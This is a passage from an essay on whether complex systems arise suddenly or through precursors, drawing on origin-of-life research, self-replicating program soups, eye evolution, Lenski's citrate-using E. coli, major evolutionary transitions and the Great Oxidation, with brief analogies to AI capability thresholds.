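False alarms also occur, because variance and correlation can rise in the same way with no tipping point near (*Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026)). *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) warns that researchers can find convincing signals before past collapses by choosing what to measure and how to filter it, and then fail to predict new ones. It also describes linked systems in which warning signs appear before the first system tips, but not before the second, which tips as a result. In a practical test, hive temperature gave no usable warning that honey bee colonies were about to collapse (*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026)).

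These methods would be hard to apply to AI. Critical slowing down occurs in a system that keeps returning to a stable state, but AI capability has been rising for years and has no such state. The absence of such signals would therefore be weak evidence that no threshold is near. Fermi's approach suits a growing system better, but it worked because he knew which number mattered and could measure it to a fraction of a percent.

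## The origin of life

Biologists explain most complex living systems by adaptation through natural selection. Selection needs a population of things that copy themselves, pass on their differences, and leave more or fewer copies because of those differences. It cannot explain where the first such population came from, and this causes trouble for anyone who claims that every complex system arises by prior adaptation:

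1. Natural selection acts only on populations that copy themselves with inherited variation.
2. At some time in the past there were no such populations, and now there are.
3. So the first of them did not arise by natural selection.
4. If the first of them was a complex system, then not every complex system arises by prior adaptation.

Someone might suggest that life came to Earth from another planet, but then the argument applies to that planet.

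The first copier must have consisted of earlier molecules, so this regress does not show that it lacked precursors. The regress also does not settle how quickly the copier appeared. Step 4 is conditional, so a defender can retreat to the claim that only systems too complicated to arise by chance need prior adaptation. The argument then depends heavily on how simple a thing can be and still copy itself. AGI differs from the first copier because the people building it are products of selection and start from earlier machines, so the regress gives no reason to expect AGI to arise without precursors.

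### Selection before life

The main reply is that something like selection acted on molecules before life existed, so chemistry gradually became life. *The prebiotic emergence of biological evolution* argues that a "Darwin-like evolutionary process must have preceded the origin of life".

Several processes might fit that description. Sunlight destroys some molecules faster than others, so the tougher ones become relatively common. In *Autocatalytic Selection as a Driver for the Origin of Life*, Williamson (2024) accepts that natural selection cannot apply before life and proposes a substitute, in which molecules become common by speeding up the reactions that produce them. According to *Systems protobiology*, Martin Nowak found a kind of selection in a computer model of growing chain molecules that did not copy themselves, and concluded that "there can be selection for replication".

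*Is pre-Darwinian evolution plausible?* objects that complexity is unlikely to keep growing without multiplication and heredity. The sunlight example illustrates why. Once the fragile molecules are gone, the process has little further effect, and if a surviving molecule happens to be slightly better at something, no other molecule inherits the improvement.

The strongest candidate for selection before life involves copying. Higgs (2026), in *How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?*, grants that evolution before life would be "a contradiction in terms" if copying required a molecule that had itself evolved. But short strands of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, can serve as templates for new strands without any such molecule. Strands that separate more easily or last longer would then leave more copies, even before any strand did anything useful. Higgs thinks the first useful strands had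 to arise by chance within the mixture rather than through this kind of selection.

The reply therefore makes it doubtful that life had a sharp first moment. The unrestricted claim still fails, because template copying also had a beginning, and selection among copies cannot have produced it. The transition from nonlife to life could also have been fast even if the boundary between them is blurred.

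### Autocatalytic sets

Some researchers think that networks of reactions sustained themselves before any molecule could be copied. A catalyst speeds up a reaction without being used up. In an autocatalytic set, a concept Kauffman introduced, the molecules catalyse one another's production, so none has to copy itself.

Hordijk, Kauffman and Steel (2011), in *Required Levels of Catalysis for Emergence of Autocatalytic Sets*, give an exact definition. It starts from a "food set" of simple molecules that the environment supplies. A group of reactions is then an autocatalytic set if it meets two conditions:

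- The group can build everything its reactions consume, starting from the food.
- Every reaction in the group has at least one catalyst that is either food or something the group can build.

Suppose that the food is two molecules, a and b, which can join into chains, and that five reactions are possible:

| Reaction | Catalyst |
|---|---|
| 1. a + b → ab | bba |
| 2. b + b → bb | ab |
| 3. bb + a → bba | bb |
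| 4. ab + ab → abab | aaa |
| 5. bb + bb → bbbb | abab |

To find the autocatalytic set, we list everything the reactions could build from the food, remove any reaction whose ingredients or catalysts are missing from the list, and repeat until nothing changes. We remove reaction 4 first, because nothing makes aaa. Without reaction 4, nothing makes abab, so we remove reaction 5 next. Reactions 1, 2 and 3 remain. Reaction 1 makes the catalyst for reaction 2, reaction 2 makes the catalyst for reaction 3, and reaction 3 makes the catalyst for reaction 1.

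At first, only a and b are present, so none of the three catalysts exists. One reaction has to happen without a catalyst, as many reactions do at a very low rate. If a and b join by chance, the resulting ab speeds up reaction 2, and the loop starts. *Autocatalytic Sets Extended (2012)* describes a set of eight reactions, found in a computer-generated chemistry, in which one group of three needed this kind of start.

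### How much catalysis a set needs

Kauffman argued that such sets become almost inevitable once a chemistry is diverse enough. *Approaches to the Origin of Life on Earth* explains that the number of possible reactions grows faster than the number of molecules. If molecules are chains of up to 5 units, with two kinds of unit, there are 62 molecules and 196 ways to join two into a longer one, or about three per molecule. With chains of up to 13 units, there are 16,382 molecules and about 180,000 ways to join them, or about eleven per molecule. If each molecule has a fixed small chance of catalysing each reaction, then at some level of diversity the catalysed reactions link up, much as random links in a network produce a giant component.

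Critics replied that Kauffman's version needed an unrealistic amount of catalysis, because the number of reactions each molecule catalyses would have to rise exponentially with the length of the longest chains. Hordijk and Steel later found in simulations that a linear rise is enough, and Elchanan Mossel and Steel then proved it. The results differ partly because Kauffman had expected a giant network covering almost every reaction, whereas the sets in these simulations usually contain only a fraction of them (*Autocatalytic sets in polymer networks with variable catalysis distributions (2016)*).

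Hordijk and colleagues found that, with chains of up to 20 letters, an autocatalytic set had an even chance of existing when each molecule catalysed only about 1.5 reactions on average. The earlier theory, which required the set to include every type of molecule, gave a figure of almost 33.

They also found a sharp threshold. When each molecule had a 1 in 100,000 chance of catalysing any given reaction, no simulated chemistry with chains of up to 12 letters contained an autocatalytic set, but 98% of those with chains of up to 13 did. The extra letter is a large step, because it doubles the number of molecules and raises the average number of reactions each one catalyses from 0.8 to 1.8. The jump would look less abrupt if the simulations had increased the diversity in smaller steps.

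Higgs reports that experimenters have not found a self-sustaining autocatalytic cycle made of small molecules. They have built autocatalytic sets from RNA, including a pair of molecules that make each other and a set of up to 16 (*Genome Evolution from Random Ligation of RNAs of Autocatalytic Sets*), but these sets require ready-made RNA fragments. Xavier, Hordijk and colleagues (2020) identified autocatalytic sets in the metabolism of microbes from ancient lineages (*Autocatalytic chemical networks at the origin of metabolism*). This fits the theory, but the networks in modern cells may have taken that form long after life began.

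*The diverse effects of side reactions on the persistence of autocatalytic cycles* names two standard criticisms. One is that side reactions would turn an autocatalytic cycle's materials into useless by-products, although a cycle can survive this if its food stays concentrated enough. The other is that such networks could evolve very little or not at all.

In the worked example, if an accident turns one molecule of bba into bbb, the network goes on making bba rather than more bbb, so the change disappears. A network can inherit a change only if it has more than one self-sustaining state, for instance if a rare molecule can switch on an extra loop that then keeps itself going. *Self-Reproduction and Darwinian Evolution in Autocatalytic Chemical Reaction Systems* recounts how Vasas and colleagues argued that one well-known type of network could not pass on its composition, and then, working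 with Kauffman on a different model, identified conditions under which a network could evolve. Autocatalytic sets may therefore explain how chemistry came to sustain itself, but they are a less convincing source of open-ended adaptation.

### RNA that copies RNA

RNA has the kind of heredity that the example network lacks. It is a chain of four types of unit, A, C, G and U. A pairs with U, and C pairs with G. Loose units can line up along a strand and join into a complementary strand, and copying the complement gives back the original. Later copies repeat any mistake, so variation is inherited. RNA can also fold up and act as a catalyst, called a ribozyme. The machinery that builds proteins in every living cell has RNA at its active site.

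In the RNA-first account, chemistry produced short random RNA strands. These strands served as templates for new copies, without help from a ribozyme, until one happened to fold into a ribozyme that copied RNA better. Higgs considers it virtually certain that RNA copied itself before cells made proteins from genes. The evidence for copying without a ribozyme is weaker, because nobody has clearly sustained it for several generations.

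Size was another obstacle, because the ribozymes that could copy RNA were about 150 to 300 units long, which made them unlikely to arise by chance and hard to copy. In *A small polymerase ribozyme that can synthesize itself and its complementary strand*, Gianni, Kwok and colleagues (2026) looked for a shorter one. They started with three pools of about 6 trillion random RNAs each and repeatedly kept the molecules that could extend a strand along a template. After 11 rounds of selection, they had three unrelated ribozymes. They mutated each one, ran seven more rounds and trimmed the best result to a 45-unit ribozyme called QT45.

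The team tested the two halves of self-copying separately, in partly frozen salt solution at −7°C. In the first test, QT45 built its complement from a mixture of all 64 possible three-unit pieces, with a yield of about 0.2% after 72 days and 94.1% of the units correct. In the second, it built a copy of itself on a complementary template, and the yield was also about 0.2% after 72 days. The second reaction needed a selected set of pieces, including one six-unit piece to stop the template from sticking to the ribozyme.

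QT45 is still far from sustaining itself. Its half-life in the team's standard conditions was about 117 days, so roughly a third of it would break down in the 72 days it took to make these few copies. Copying errors are also a problem. A model by Gianni and colleagues suggests that less than 0.5% of the population would remain active at the measured error rates, compared with about 12% if accuracy rose to 97.4%.

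The average number of copies a ribozyme makes before it breaks down has a threshold at one, like the factor k in Fermi's reactor. Even if a mixture contained a range of slightly better and slightly worse ribozymes, the first to pass that threshold would cause a sudden change.

Gianni and colleagues estimate that only about one random sequence in 10 million billion would fold like QT45, so the pools in their experiment were unlikely to contain one. They infer that many other short sequences can copy RNA. If so, the first copier may have been simple enough to arise by chance, without prior adaptation. In this experiment, however, researchers supplied the materials and did the selecting.

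### From one replicator to five

It is easier to study what happens once a replicator exists. *Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network* (Mizuuchi, Furubayashi and Ichihashi, 2022) reports an experiment that began with a single type of RNA carrying the gene for an enzyme that copies RNA. Tiny water droplets in oil held the RNA together with protein-making machinery from the bacterium *E. coli*. In each round, the RNA replicated for five hours at 37°C. The researchers then diluted the droplets fivefold with fresh ones and stirred them so that they merged and split. They ran 240 rounds, or 1,200 hours.

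Copying errors soon produced parasites, shortened RNAs that had lost the gene and relied on enzymes made from other RNAs. For much of the experiment, lineages rose and fell in turn. By the last 50 rounds or so, five lineages coexisted fairly stably, three of them "hosts" that carried the gene and two parasites. The enzyme from one host copied all five. Two more runs, which branched off from an early stage, also produced several coexisting lineages, with different mutations.

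When the team restarted the process with one isolated RNA from each lineage, four persisted for at least 22 rounds and the fifth died out. They suspect the fifth had depended on a rarer RNA that they had not isolated.

Mizuuchi and colleagues showed that selection can build a small ecosystem from one replicator within weeks. But they supplied a working gene and the machinery of a modern cell, so their result is about how complexity grows after copying begins.

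### Self-replicating programs

Computer simulations can start earlier, with no replicator. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. They used a simple programming language in which 10 of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, such as "move along the string", "repeat" and "copy one byte", and most of the others do nothing.

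In each epoch, the computer joined random pairs of programs end to end, ran each pair as a single program for a limited number of steps, then separated the halves and returned them to the soup. Instructions and data shared the same string, so a running program could overwrite itself and its partner. Nothing in the system rewarded copying or set any other goal.

Little seemed to happen for a long time, and then a program that copied itself over its partners would fill the soup. The team detected these takeovers by compressing the soup, since many copies of one program compress much better than random bytes. In one run they also tagged the roughly 8 million original bytes to trace where each went. The number of distinct tags still present levelled off at around 3 million in soups without a takeover, but in this run it fell abruptly soon after the first replicator appeared, at about epoch 2,355,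 and descendants of a few bytes came to dominate.

Of 1,000 runs, 40% had a takeover within 16,000 epochs, and a few had one almost at once. These runs included random mutations, which changed 0.024% of the bytes. Takeovers were about as common without mutation. In another 1,000 runs, with no mutation and the pattern of pairings fixed in advance, about half had a takeover.

The random starting programs could have included a replicator. To check, the team ran 1,000 soups for only 128 epochs, and 3 had a takeover. When they planted a hand-written replicator in each soup, only 22% had a takeover, because other programs often destroyed the replicator first. These figures suggest that only one or two soups in a hundred started with a replicator.

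Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mainly because programs interact and modify themselves. A follow-up from the same Google team revised this. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that tests whether an individual program can copy itself, so they no longer had to wait for a takeover. Using a variant of the language, they compared the soup with a computer that simply generated random programs:

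| Method | Average number of programs tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Programs interact in a soup | 5 million |
| Random programs, all byte values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random programs with the soup's own mix of bytes | 1.7 million |
| Random programs in which about half the bytes are instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the useful number 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

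Random search with a well-chosen mix of bytes thus easily beat the soup. With that last mix, it still beat the soup when the computer changed only about one byte in 200 at a time. Knierim and colleagues also cancelled interactions that assembled copied pieces into more elaborate ones. Replicators still appeared, but they no longer took over.

The two studies distinguish the search for a replicator from its takeover of the soup. In this language, a replicator can appear by luck, without a series of weaker replicators before it. There was some preparation, though, because by the time of a takeover the soup's mix of bytes had become about 17 times as likely as a uniform mix to yield a replicator. The takeover is the abrupt part, since a replicator that doubled its numbers at every step would fill the soup in only 17 steps.

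This is the clearest case so far of a new function that arises suddenly and without prior selection for it. But the designers supplied a great deal that early chemistry did not provide automatically. Their language has one instruction that copies a byte and another that repeats instructions. The computer runs every program without requiring it to obtain energy, stores it without decay, and places a target right next to it.

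The choice of language also matters. In a version of the language Forth, where a single byte can copy itself, replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 epochs. Those that copied whole programs developed from the one-byte kind, so the build-up from weaker versions was gradual, though quick. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, no replicator appeared in billions of executions. The shortest one the team could write took 60 bytes, and even a modified version of the language needed 25. Hand-written replicators spread readily in both versions of SUBLEQ, so the obstacle was forming the first one.

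### The last universal common ancestor

The evolutionary tree of living cells has one root, the last universal common ancestor, or LUCA. LUCA is the most recent ancestor that all of today's cells share, and other living things came before it.

*The nature of the last universal common ancestor* (Moody, Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues, 2024) estimates that LUCA lived about 4.2 billion years ago (range 4.09 to 4.33 billion). The estimate uses five pairs of genes, each pair created by a duplication before LUCA. Both copies then passed through the same later splits between lineages, so each fossil date could calibrate the tree twice.

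Researchers reconstructed the genes of LUCA, the last universal common ancestor, by comparing 700 modern genomes, half from bacteria and half from archaea, the other main branch of simple cells. For each family of genes, they estimated the probability that LUCA had it. They then used these probabilities and data from modern genomes to estimate that LUCA had 2,657 proteins, with a range of 2,451 to 2,855. That would make LUCA about as complex as many living bacteria. It probably had parts of an immune system, so viruses may already have been attacking cells.

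The total is much less secure than its narrow range suggests, because it adds up many families that each have a low probability. Only 399 families passed the team's strictest test. Earlier studies had put between 80 and 1,529 gene families in LUCA, and *The Unfinished Reconstructed Nature of the Last Universal Common Ancestor* (Delaye, 2024) shows that different methods identify only partly overlapping sets of proteins. *The last universal common ancestor* (Weiss, Preiner and colleagues, 2018) placed LUCA much nearer the beginning of life, as an ancestor that "witnessed the onset of Darwinian evolution".

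The duplicated genes are good evidence against such an early position, since they show that genes were already being copied and diverging before LUCA. If Moody and colleagues are even roughly right, most of the basic parts of a cell had evolved by LUCA's time. LUCA also had contemporaries whose lines have since died out, and the intermediate stages that led to it left no separate descendants that we know of. A system can therefore seem to begin abruptly because its precursors have disappeared.

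This build-up was fairly quick by geological standards. The collision that formed the Moon, which would have sterilised the planet, happened about 4.51 billion years ago. That left between 180 and 420 million years to get from the first chemistry to LUCA. Nobody knows how much of that time passed before the first replicator appeared, and how much evolution took afterwards.

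## Evolutionary novelties and the preparation behind them

Once cells were copying themselves and passing on their differences, natural selection could turn old structures into new ones. In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Charles Darwin argued that it does so only in small steps, each useful to the organism that has it. Biologists call this view gradualism. Darwin wrote that finding a complex organ that could not possibly have formed by "numerous, successive, slight modifications" would refute it.

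Darwin's test is very hard to fail, because a critic would have to prove that no path of small steps exists. Passing it doesn't show that evolution took such a path, so gradualism could pass and still be wrong about how a particular organ arose.

### The eye

Darwin considered the eye a hard case. In 1994 the biologists Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger estimated how long one would take to evolve. They began with a flat patch of light-sensitive cells between a transparent layer and a layer of dark pigment, and changed its shape by 1% at a time, allowing only changes that sharpened the image. The patch sank into a cup, the opening of the cup narrowed, and part of the clear filling condensed into a lens. This took 1,829 steps, which together amount to an 80-million-fold change (1.01 to the power 1,829).

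To convert steps into time, they used a formula from animal breeding:

change per generation = h² × i × V

Here h² is the share of the variation that offspring inherit, i is the strength of selection, and V is how much individuals differ relative to the average. Nilsson and Pelger chose cautious values of 0.5, 0.01 and 0.01, which give a change of 0.005% per generation. At that rate, an 80-million-fold change takes about 364,000 generations, which is less than half a million years for a small animal that breeds once a year.

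*The Evolution of Complex Organs* points out that this work is a theoretical model, although people often call it a simulation. The model assumes a patch that already detects light, steady selection for sharper vision, and an animal that can use whatever the eye detects. *Exploring the Tempo of Eye Evolution through a Web Interface Application* supports the estimate after varying the assumptions, but notes that the model may be limited to the eye's geometry.

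The starting patch had its own long history. Nilsson (2009), in *The evolution of eyes and visually guided behaviour*, lists four innovations that led to efficient eyes: good light-sensitive pigments, dark pigment that shows where light comes from, folded membranes that hold more of the light-sensitive pigment, and focusing optics. The 1994 calculation starts with both pigments in place and leaves out the folding. According to *The new biology*, a well-known 1977 study concluded that light-sensitive organs had evolved 40 to 65 times, essentially from scratch. Biologists later found that very different animals build their eyes with related genes.

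The eye strongly supports the argument from precursors, because the intermediate forms between a light-sensitive patch and an eye with a lens are weaker but still useful. Even so, half a million years is less than a thousandth of the time since the oldest known fossil eyes.

### Large mutations and punctuated equilibria

The geneticist Richard Goldschmidt rejected gradualism in *The Material Basis of Evolution* (1940). He thought small mutations produce variety within a species, but a new species needs a single large change, such as a rearrangement of the chromosomes. Most such mutants would be monsters, but a few would be "hopeful monsters" that happened to suit a way of life. In Goldschmidt's terms, a Manx cat, whose tail bones have fused, is just a monster, but the same mutation in an early bird could have spread its tail feathers into a fan and improved its flight.

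The statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher had already given the main objection in 1930, when he compared an organism to a microscope that is nearly in focus. A tiny random turn of the knob has about an even chance of improving the image, while a large one will almost certainly make it worse. An organism with a large mutation might also find no mate. For these reasons, large helpful mutations are rare, but not impossible.

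Many people confuse Goldschmidt's theory with punctuated equilibria, which the palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould proposed in 1972. They argued that most species change little for millions of years, and that most change happens when a small, isolated population splits off and becomes a new species. The split rarely leaves fossils, so the new species seems to appear suddenly in the rocks.

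Their claim is about the pace of change over geological time and requires no jump from one generation to the next. Gould later suggested that a split might take about 1% of the time the species then lasts, or 50,000 years for a species that lasts five million. At Nilsson and Pelger's rate of 0.005% per generation, 50,000 generations, at one a year, could make one part of the body twelve times as large. Every parent would closely resemble its offspring, but a geologist might find the small form in one layer and the large form in the next.

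### Citrate in Lenski's bacteria

Fossils rarely show the steps of an evolutionary change in order, but biologists can preserve those steps in the laboratory. In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single ancestor. Every day, his team moves 1% of each population into fresh medium, where it goes through about 6.6 generations. The team freezes samples every 500 generations and can revive them later.

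The medium contains a little glucose, which the bacteria eat, and twelve times as much citrate, which they cannot take up when oxygen is present. The citrate is there by accident. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, trace the amount to a 1950 recipe for an unrelated penicillin procedure, which later laboratories copied unchanged.

After about 15 years, by generation 31,500, a few bacteria in one of the twelve populations had begun to use citrate very weakly. Soon after generation 33,000, bacteria that used it much better became the majority, and the population grew several-fold.

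The trait might have taken so long to appear because it needed one extremely rare mutation, which could have happened at any time, or because it needed earlier mutations to prepare the way. Blount, Borland and Lenski tested these explanations in 2008 by reviving frozen bacteria and letting them evolve again. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) reports that no citrate users appeared among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells descended from bacteria of the first 15,000 generations. Altogether, the replays used 270 clones (samples that each descend from a single cell) and produced 17 citrate users, all from clones of generation 20,000 or later. Something in the population's history had made the trait more likely, although it was still very rare.

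In *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (2012), Blount, Barrick and colleagues then sequenced 29 clones and divided the change into three stages.

- *Potentiation* made the trait possible. Three lineages had lived side by side for more than 10,000 generations. In the replays, 8 of the 37 clones from the lineage that later used citrate produced new citrate users, compared with 4 of the 152 from the other two. The team inferred that at least two earlier mutations had helped, one before the lineages split and one afterwards.
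- *Actualisation* produced the trait. The bacteria already had a gene, *citT*, for a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but the gene was active only without oxygen. A copying accident duplicated a stretch of 2,933 DNA letters. This put one copy of *citT* next to the switch of a neighbouring gene that is active with oxygen.
- *Refinement* made the trait useful. Later bacteria carried up to nine copies of the new arrangement. They also gained a mutation that activated a second transporter, *dctA*, which brings back a substance that *citT* sends out in exchange for citrate.

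The first citrate users grew poorly on citrate. When the team put a single copy of the new arrangement into a related strain, the strain took more than 60 hours after the glucose ran out to start growing on citrate, and then grew erratically. In the main experiment, it would have had less than a day before the next transfer.

Only a few mutations were involved. According to *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation*, strains with just the duplication and the *dctA* mutation can use all the citrate. The difficulty was that a cell with only the first mutation had to survive long enough to acquire the second.

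### The dispute about the long wait

Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, argued that the 15-year delay was an artefact of Lenski's conditions. They fed *E. coli* only citrate, or citrate with a trace of glucose or glycerol, and usually left it in the same flask for a week at a time. They obtained 46 independent citrate users, some in as few as 12 generations. None came from bacteria without *citT*. Lenski's ancestral strain produced citrate users in 6 of 12 flasks within nine weeks, although the team did not continue these cultures to the refinement stage. The mutations were the same type as in Lenski's population, and the team concluded that no new gene function had evolved.

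The two sets of results are compatible. A cell that needs 60 hours to start growing on citrate gains almost nothing if its food is renewed every day, but it has days left to grow if the next transfer is a week away. The choice of strain also mattered. Most of the 46 came from the K-12 strain, which turns on *dctA* by itself, whereas Lenski's strain needs a mutation to do so (*Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*).

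Leon and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the 2012 study, explained why citrate use took so long to evolve under Lenski's conditions. They put an active copy of *citT* into the ancestor and 23 of its descendants and competed each strain against an otherwise identical one. The gene gave the ancestor a barely detectable advantage of about 1%, so early citrate users would have lost to bacteria with mutations that improved growth on glucose by much more. It harmed 11 of the 23 descendants, lowering fitness by more than 20% in five of them. Citrate use had a good chance only after further mutations had removed this harm and competition over glucose had slowed.

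*Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* describes a possible source of the preparation. Some of the bacteria had adapted to feeding on acetate that others released, and this seems to have changed their metabolism so that citrate became slightly beneficial.

Van Hofwegen and colleagues were therefore right that *E. coli* does not always need 31,000 generations of preparation, but their experiments do not show that history was unimportant in Lenski's experiment. In *Similar Data, Different Conclusions*, Taylor describes the resulting debate as "more about semantics than science". Part of it was about whether moving an old gene next to a different switch counts as something new.

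The test for weaker versions gives a mixed result for the same reason. If the function is growing on citrate with oxygen present, nothing in this lineage had done it before, even badly, and the precursor was a part with another use. If the function is bringing citrate into a cell, the bacteria could already do it.

Either way, measuring citrate use would not have revealed the preparation. The population did not use citrate for 31,000 generations, and only the replays showed that it had become more likely to evolve the ability. A single mutation then started citrate use, but the effect was small at first, and the population did not expand until roughly seven months later. Someone who recorded only the culture's density would have seen a sudden rise and attributed the start of citrate use to the wrong mutation.

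### Three candidates for a jump

Chromosome doubling can produce a new plant species within a generation or two. In the early 20th century, settlers brought several European species of goatsbeard (*Tragopogon*), a relative of the dandelion, to the north-western United States. Each has 12 chromosomes. Their hybrids are nearly sterile because chromosomes from different species do not pair properly when the plant makes pollen and eggs. In 1950 the botanist Marion Ownbey described fertile plants there with 24 chromosomes. Doubling had given every chromosome an exact partner, so the new plants could breed with one another, but usually not with either parent species.

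New species of flowering plants commonly arise along with an increase in chromosome sets. Wood and colleagues estimated in 2009 that about 15% of them do.

The precursors of the new goatsbeards were two complete plants that already did nearly everything the new ones do. There was no intermediate form that was only partly separated from the parent species. The chromosome number jumped, but the plant's organisation hardly changed, so a new species appeared suddenly without much new complexity.

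**Mitochondria.** Animals, plants and fungi consist of eukaryotic cells, which have a nucleus and usually mitochondria, the compartments that release energy from food. Mitochondria descend from a bacterium that came to live inside another cell, an archaeon. According to *Energetics and genetics across the prokaryote-eukaryote divide*, eukaryotes arose only once in four billion years, although bacteria are known to live inside other bacteria in a few cases. A typical eukaryotic cell has about 1,000 times the volume of a bacterium. *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions* calls the origin of eukaryotic cells arguably the greatest jump in complexity in the history of life.

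The archaeon and the bacterium that combined to form eukaryotic cells were both complete cells with long histories, and the bacterium probably already released energy in much the same way as mitochondria do now. No known living species is halfway between an archaeon with a bacterium inside it and a full eukaryotic cell. Since 2015, however, biologists have found archaea with genes for proteins once thought unique to eukaryotes, so part of the preparation is now known.

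One cell can enter another in a moment, but the cell inside takes far longer to become an organelle. *Genome expansion in early eukaryotes drove the transition from lateral gene transfer* describes how the bacterium lost many of its genes and transferred others to its host. Estimates of the time between the first eukaryotic ancestor and the last common ancestor of all living eukaryotes run to hundreds of millions of years.

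**Genes from non-coding DNA.** Most new genes begin as copies of old ones, but some come from DNA that did not code for any protein. One such gene protects northern cod from freezing. Its protein, which is mostly a sequence of three amino acids repeated many times, stops ice crystals from growing in the fish's blood. In 2019 Zhuang and colleagues traced the gene to a short piece of non-coding DNA that had duplicated repeatedly and then acquired a switch that turned it on.

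The only precursor of such a gene is DNA that had never coded for a working protein, and no weaker antifreeze came before it. This is the nearest thing in biology to a working part that first forms in its present role. It is less surprising than it sounds, because useful proteins are not vanishingly rare. Keefe and Szostak searched 6 trillion random proteins in 2001 and estimated that about 1 in 100 billion could bind ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells.

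A gene of this type is a counterexample to the claim that every new part once had a different function. But it is a single, simple part, and it works only because the cell already has elaborate machinery for reading genes. None of the three candidates is a complex system that appeared all at once from ingredients alone.

### The major transitions

In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry listed eight changes in how living things store and pass on information. They run from the first enclosed groups of copying molecules through chromosomes, the genetic code, eukaryotic cells, sex, multicellular bodies and insect colonies to human societies with language. In many of them, units that could once reproduce alone came to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. For example, the ancestors of mitochondria lived freely, and most ants never breed.

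Transitions of this kind have precursors by definition, because they merge things that already existed. The list is therefore not independent evidence that complex systems always have precursors, and it does not show how fast each transition happened. *The Biological Big Bang model for the major transitions in evolution* proposes bursts of rapid change, in which organisms exchanged and recombined genes freely, followed by slower evolution along separate branches.

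Muro, Ballesteros and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of eukaryotes as an evolutionary algorithmic phase transition*, argue that eukaryotes arose at a threshold. They compared the average lengths of genes and proteins in 6,519 species. It takes three DNA letters to specify one unit of a protein. In bacteria and archaea, proteins accordingly lengthen in step with genes, up to an average of about 1,500 letters per gene. Beyond that, genes go on getting longer but proteins stay at around 500 units, because almost all the extra DNA is non-coding. The non-coding share of an average gene of length L is then roughly:

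share = 1 − 1,500/L

It is zero at the threshold, 50% at 3,000 letters and 98% at the human average of about 68,000.

They explain this by comparing evolution to a search. Each added amino acid multiplies the number of possible proteins by 20, so useful longer proteins became too hard to find. Non-coding DNA offered a way around this because it helps regulate genes and allows one gene to produce several proteins.

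Muro and colleagues describe the change as abrupt yet continuous, like the appearance of the giant component in a random network. It is abrupt only relative to gene length. In their model, average gene length grows by about 0.1% every million years, so the non-coding share would take nearly 100 million years to rise from zero to 9%.

The pattern among living species is clear, but its history is less certain. Muro and colleagues call their data a "photo finish" because they reconstruct history from organisms alive today. They calculate that genes reached the threshold about 2.6 billion years ago, within the range of estimates for the first eukaryotes. But they assume that LUCA, the last universal common ancestor, lived 3.6 billion years ago. At the same growth rate, but with Moody and colleagues' date of 4.2 billion years ago for LUCA, genes would have reached the threshold about 3.2 billion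 years ago, earlier than the estimates for the first eukaryotes. The model also doesn't explain why an archaeon and a bacterium merged.

### Multicellular yeast

Biologists can watch a simpler version of the transition to multicellular life in the laboratory. In 2012 William Ratcliff and colleagues reported an experiment with ten populations of brewer's yeast, which normally lives as single cells. Every day they let the flasks stand for a while and kept only the yeast that sank to the bottom. Clumps sink faster than single cells, and within 60 days all ten populations consisted mainly of snowflake-shaped clusters.

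A single mutation can produce these clusters by disabling *ACE2*, a gene that helps new cells separate from their parents. Without that separation, the cells stay attached after they divide. The clusters reproduce when branches break off and grow.

The clusters took longer to become large and strong. The group continued the experiment to 600 daily rounds, or about 3,000 generations, and Bozdag and colleagues described the results in 2023. In the populations that lived without using oxygen, the clusters had become about 20,000 times as large, big enough to see with the naked eye, and about 10,000 times as tough. Their cells had grown longer, and their branches had become entangled.

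As with citrate, one mutation started the new trait and many others improved it. The precursor was ordinary cell division with its last step missing, and the starting population had no weaker version of the attached groups of cells. The experiment shows that a first step towards multicellular life can be easy, but the researchers selected directly for sinking, and some wild yeasts already form clumps. The clusters also have nothing like an animal's many cell types.

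### The Great Oxidation

The oxygen that first built up in the air during the Great Oxidation came from cyanobacteria, microbes that use sunlight to split water and release oxygen as waste. Their ancestors probably harvested light without producing oxygen, as many bacteria still do. Cyanobacteria also combine two light-capturing systems that other bacteria have only separately. They therefore had precursors of every kind, including weaker versions.

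For a long time their oxygen did not build up in the air, because iron in the sea and gases from volcanoes reacted with it. Chemical traces in rocks suggest that some oxygen was present in places by 2.5 billion years ago. Eventually they produced oxygen faster than these reactions removed it. Luo and colleagues (2016) dated this change to 2.33 billion years ago and estimated that it took 1 to 10 million years, based on the disappearance of a pattern in sulphur that forms only when the air contains almost no oxygen. Poulton and colleagues (2021) found instead that oxygen rose and fell for about 200 million years before it became permanent.

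The rise in oxygen may have had a threshold of its own. Goldblatt, Lenton and Watson proposed in 2006 that the atmosphere had two stable states, one with very little oxygen and one with much more. Once there is enough oxygen, an ozone layer forms and blocks ultraviolet light that drives some oxygen-destroying reactions. A small increase in oxygen supply could then have moved the atmosphere from the low state to the high one.

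Most organisms had evolved where there was little or no oxygen. Inside cells, oxygen forms compounds that damage DNA and disable some enzymes, and many microbes still die when exposed to air. Cyanobacteria had a long ancestry, but that did not protect neighbouring organisms from the oxygen they released.

The rise in oxygen may plausibly have caused a mass extinction, as popular accounts often say, but microbes leave too few fossils to show how many kinds died out. Bacteria can go through thousands of generations in a year, so even if oxygen rose in as little as a million years, many lineages had time to evolve defences, and those that lived beside cyanobacteria had probably started earlier. Other lineages never adapted to oxygen and survived where it does not reach, in deep mud and later in the guts of animals.

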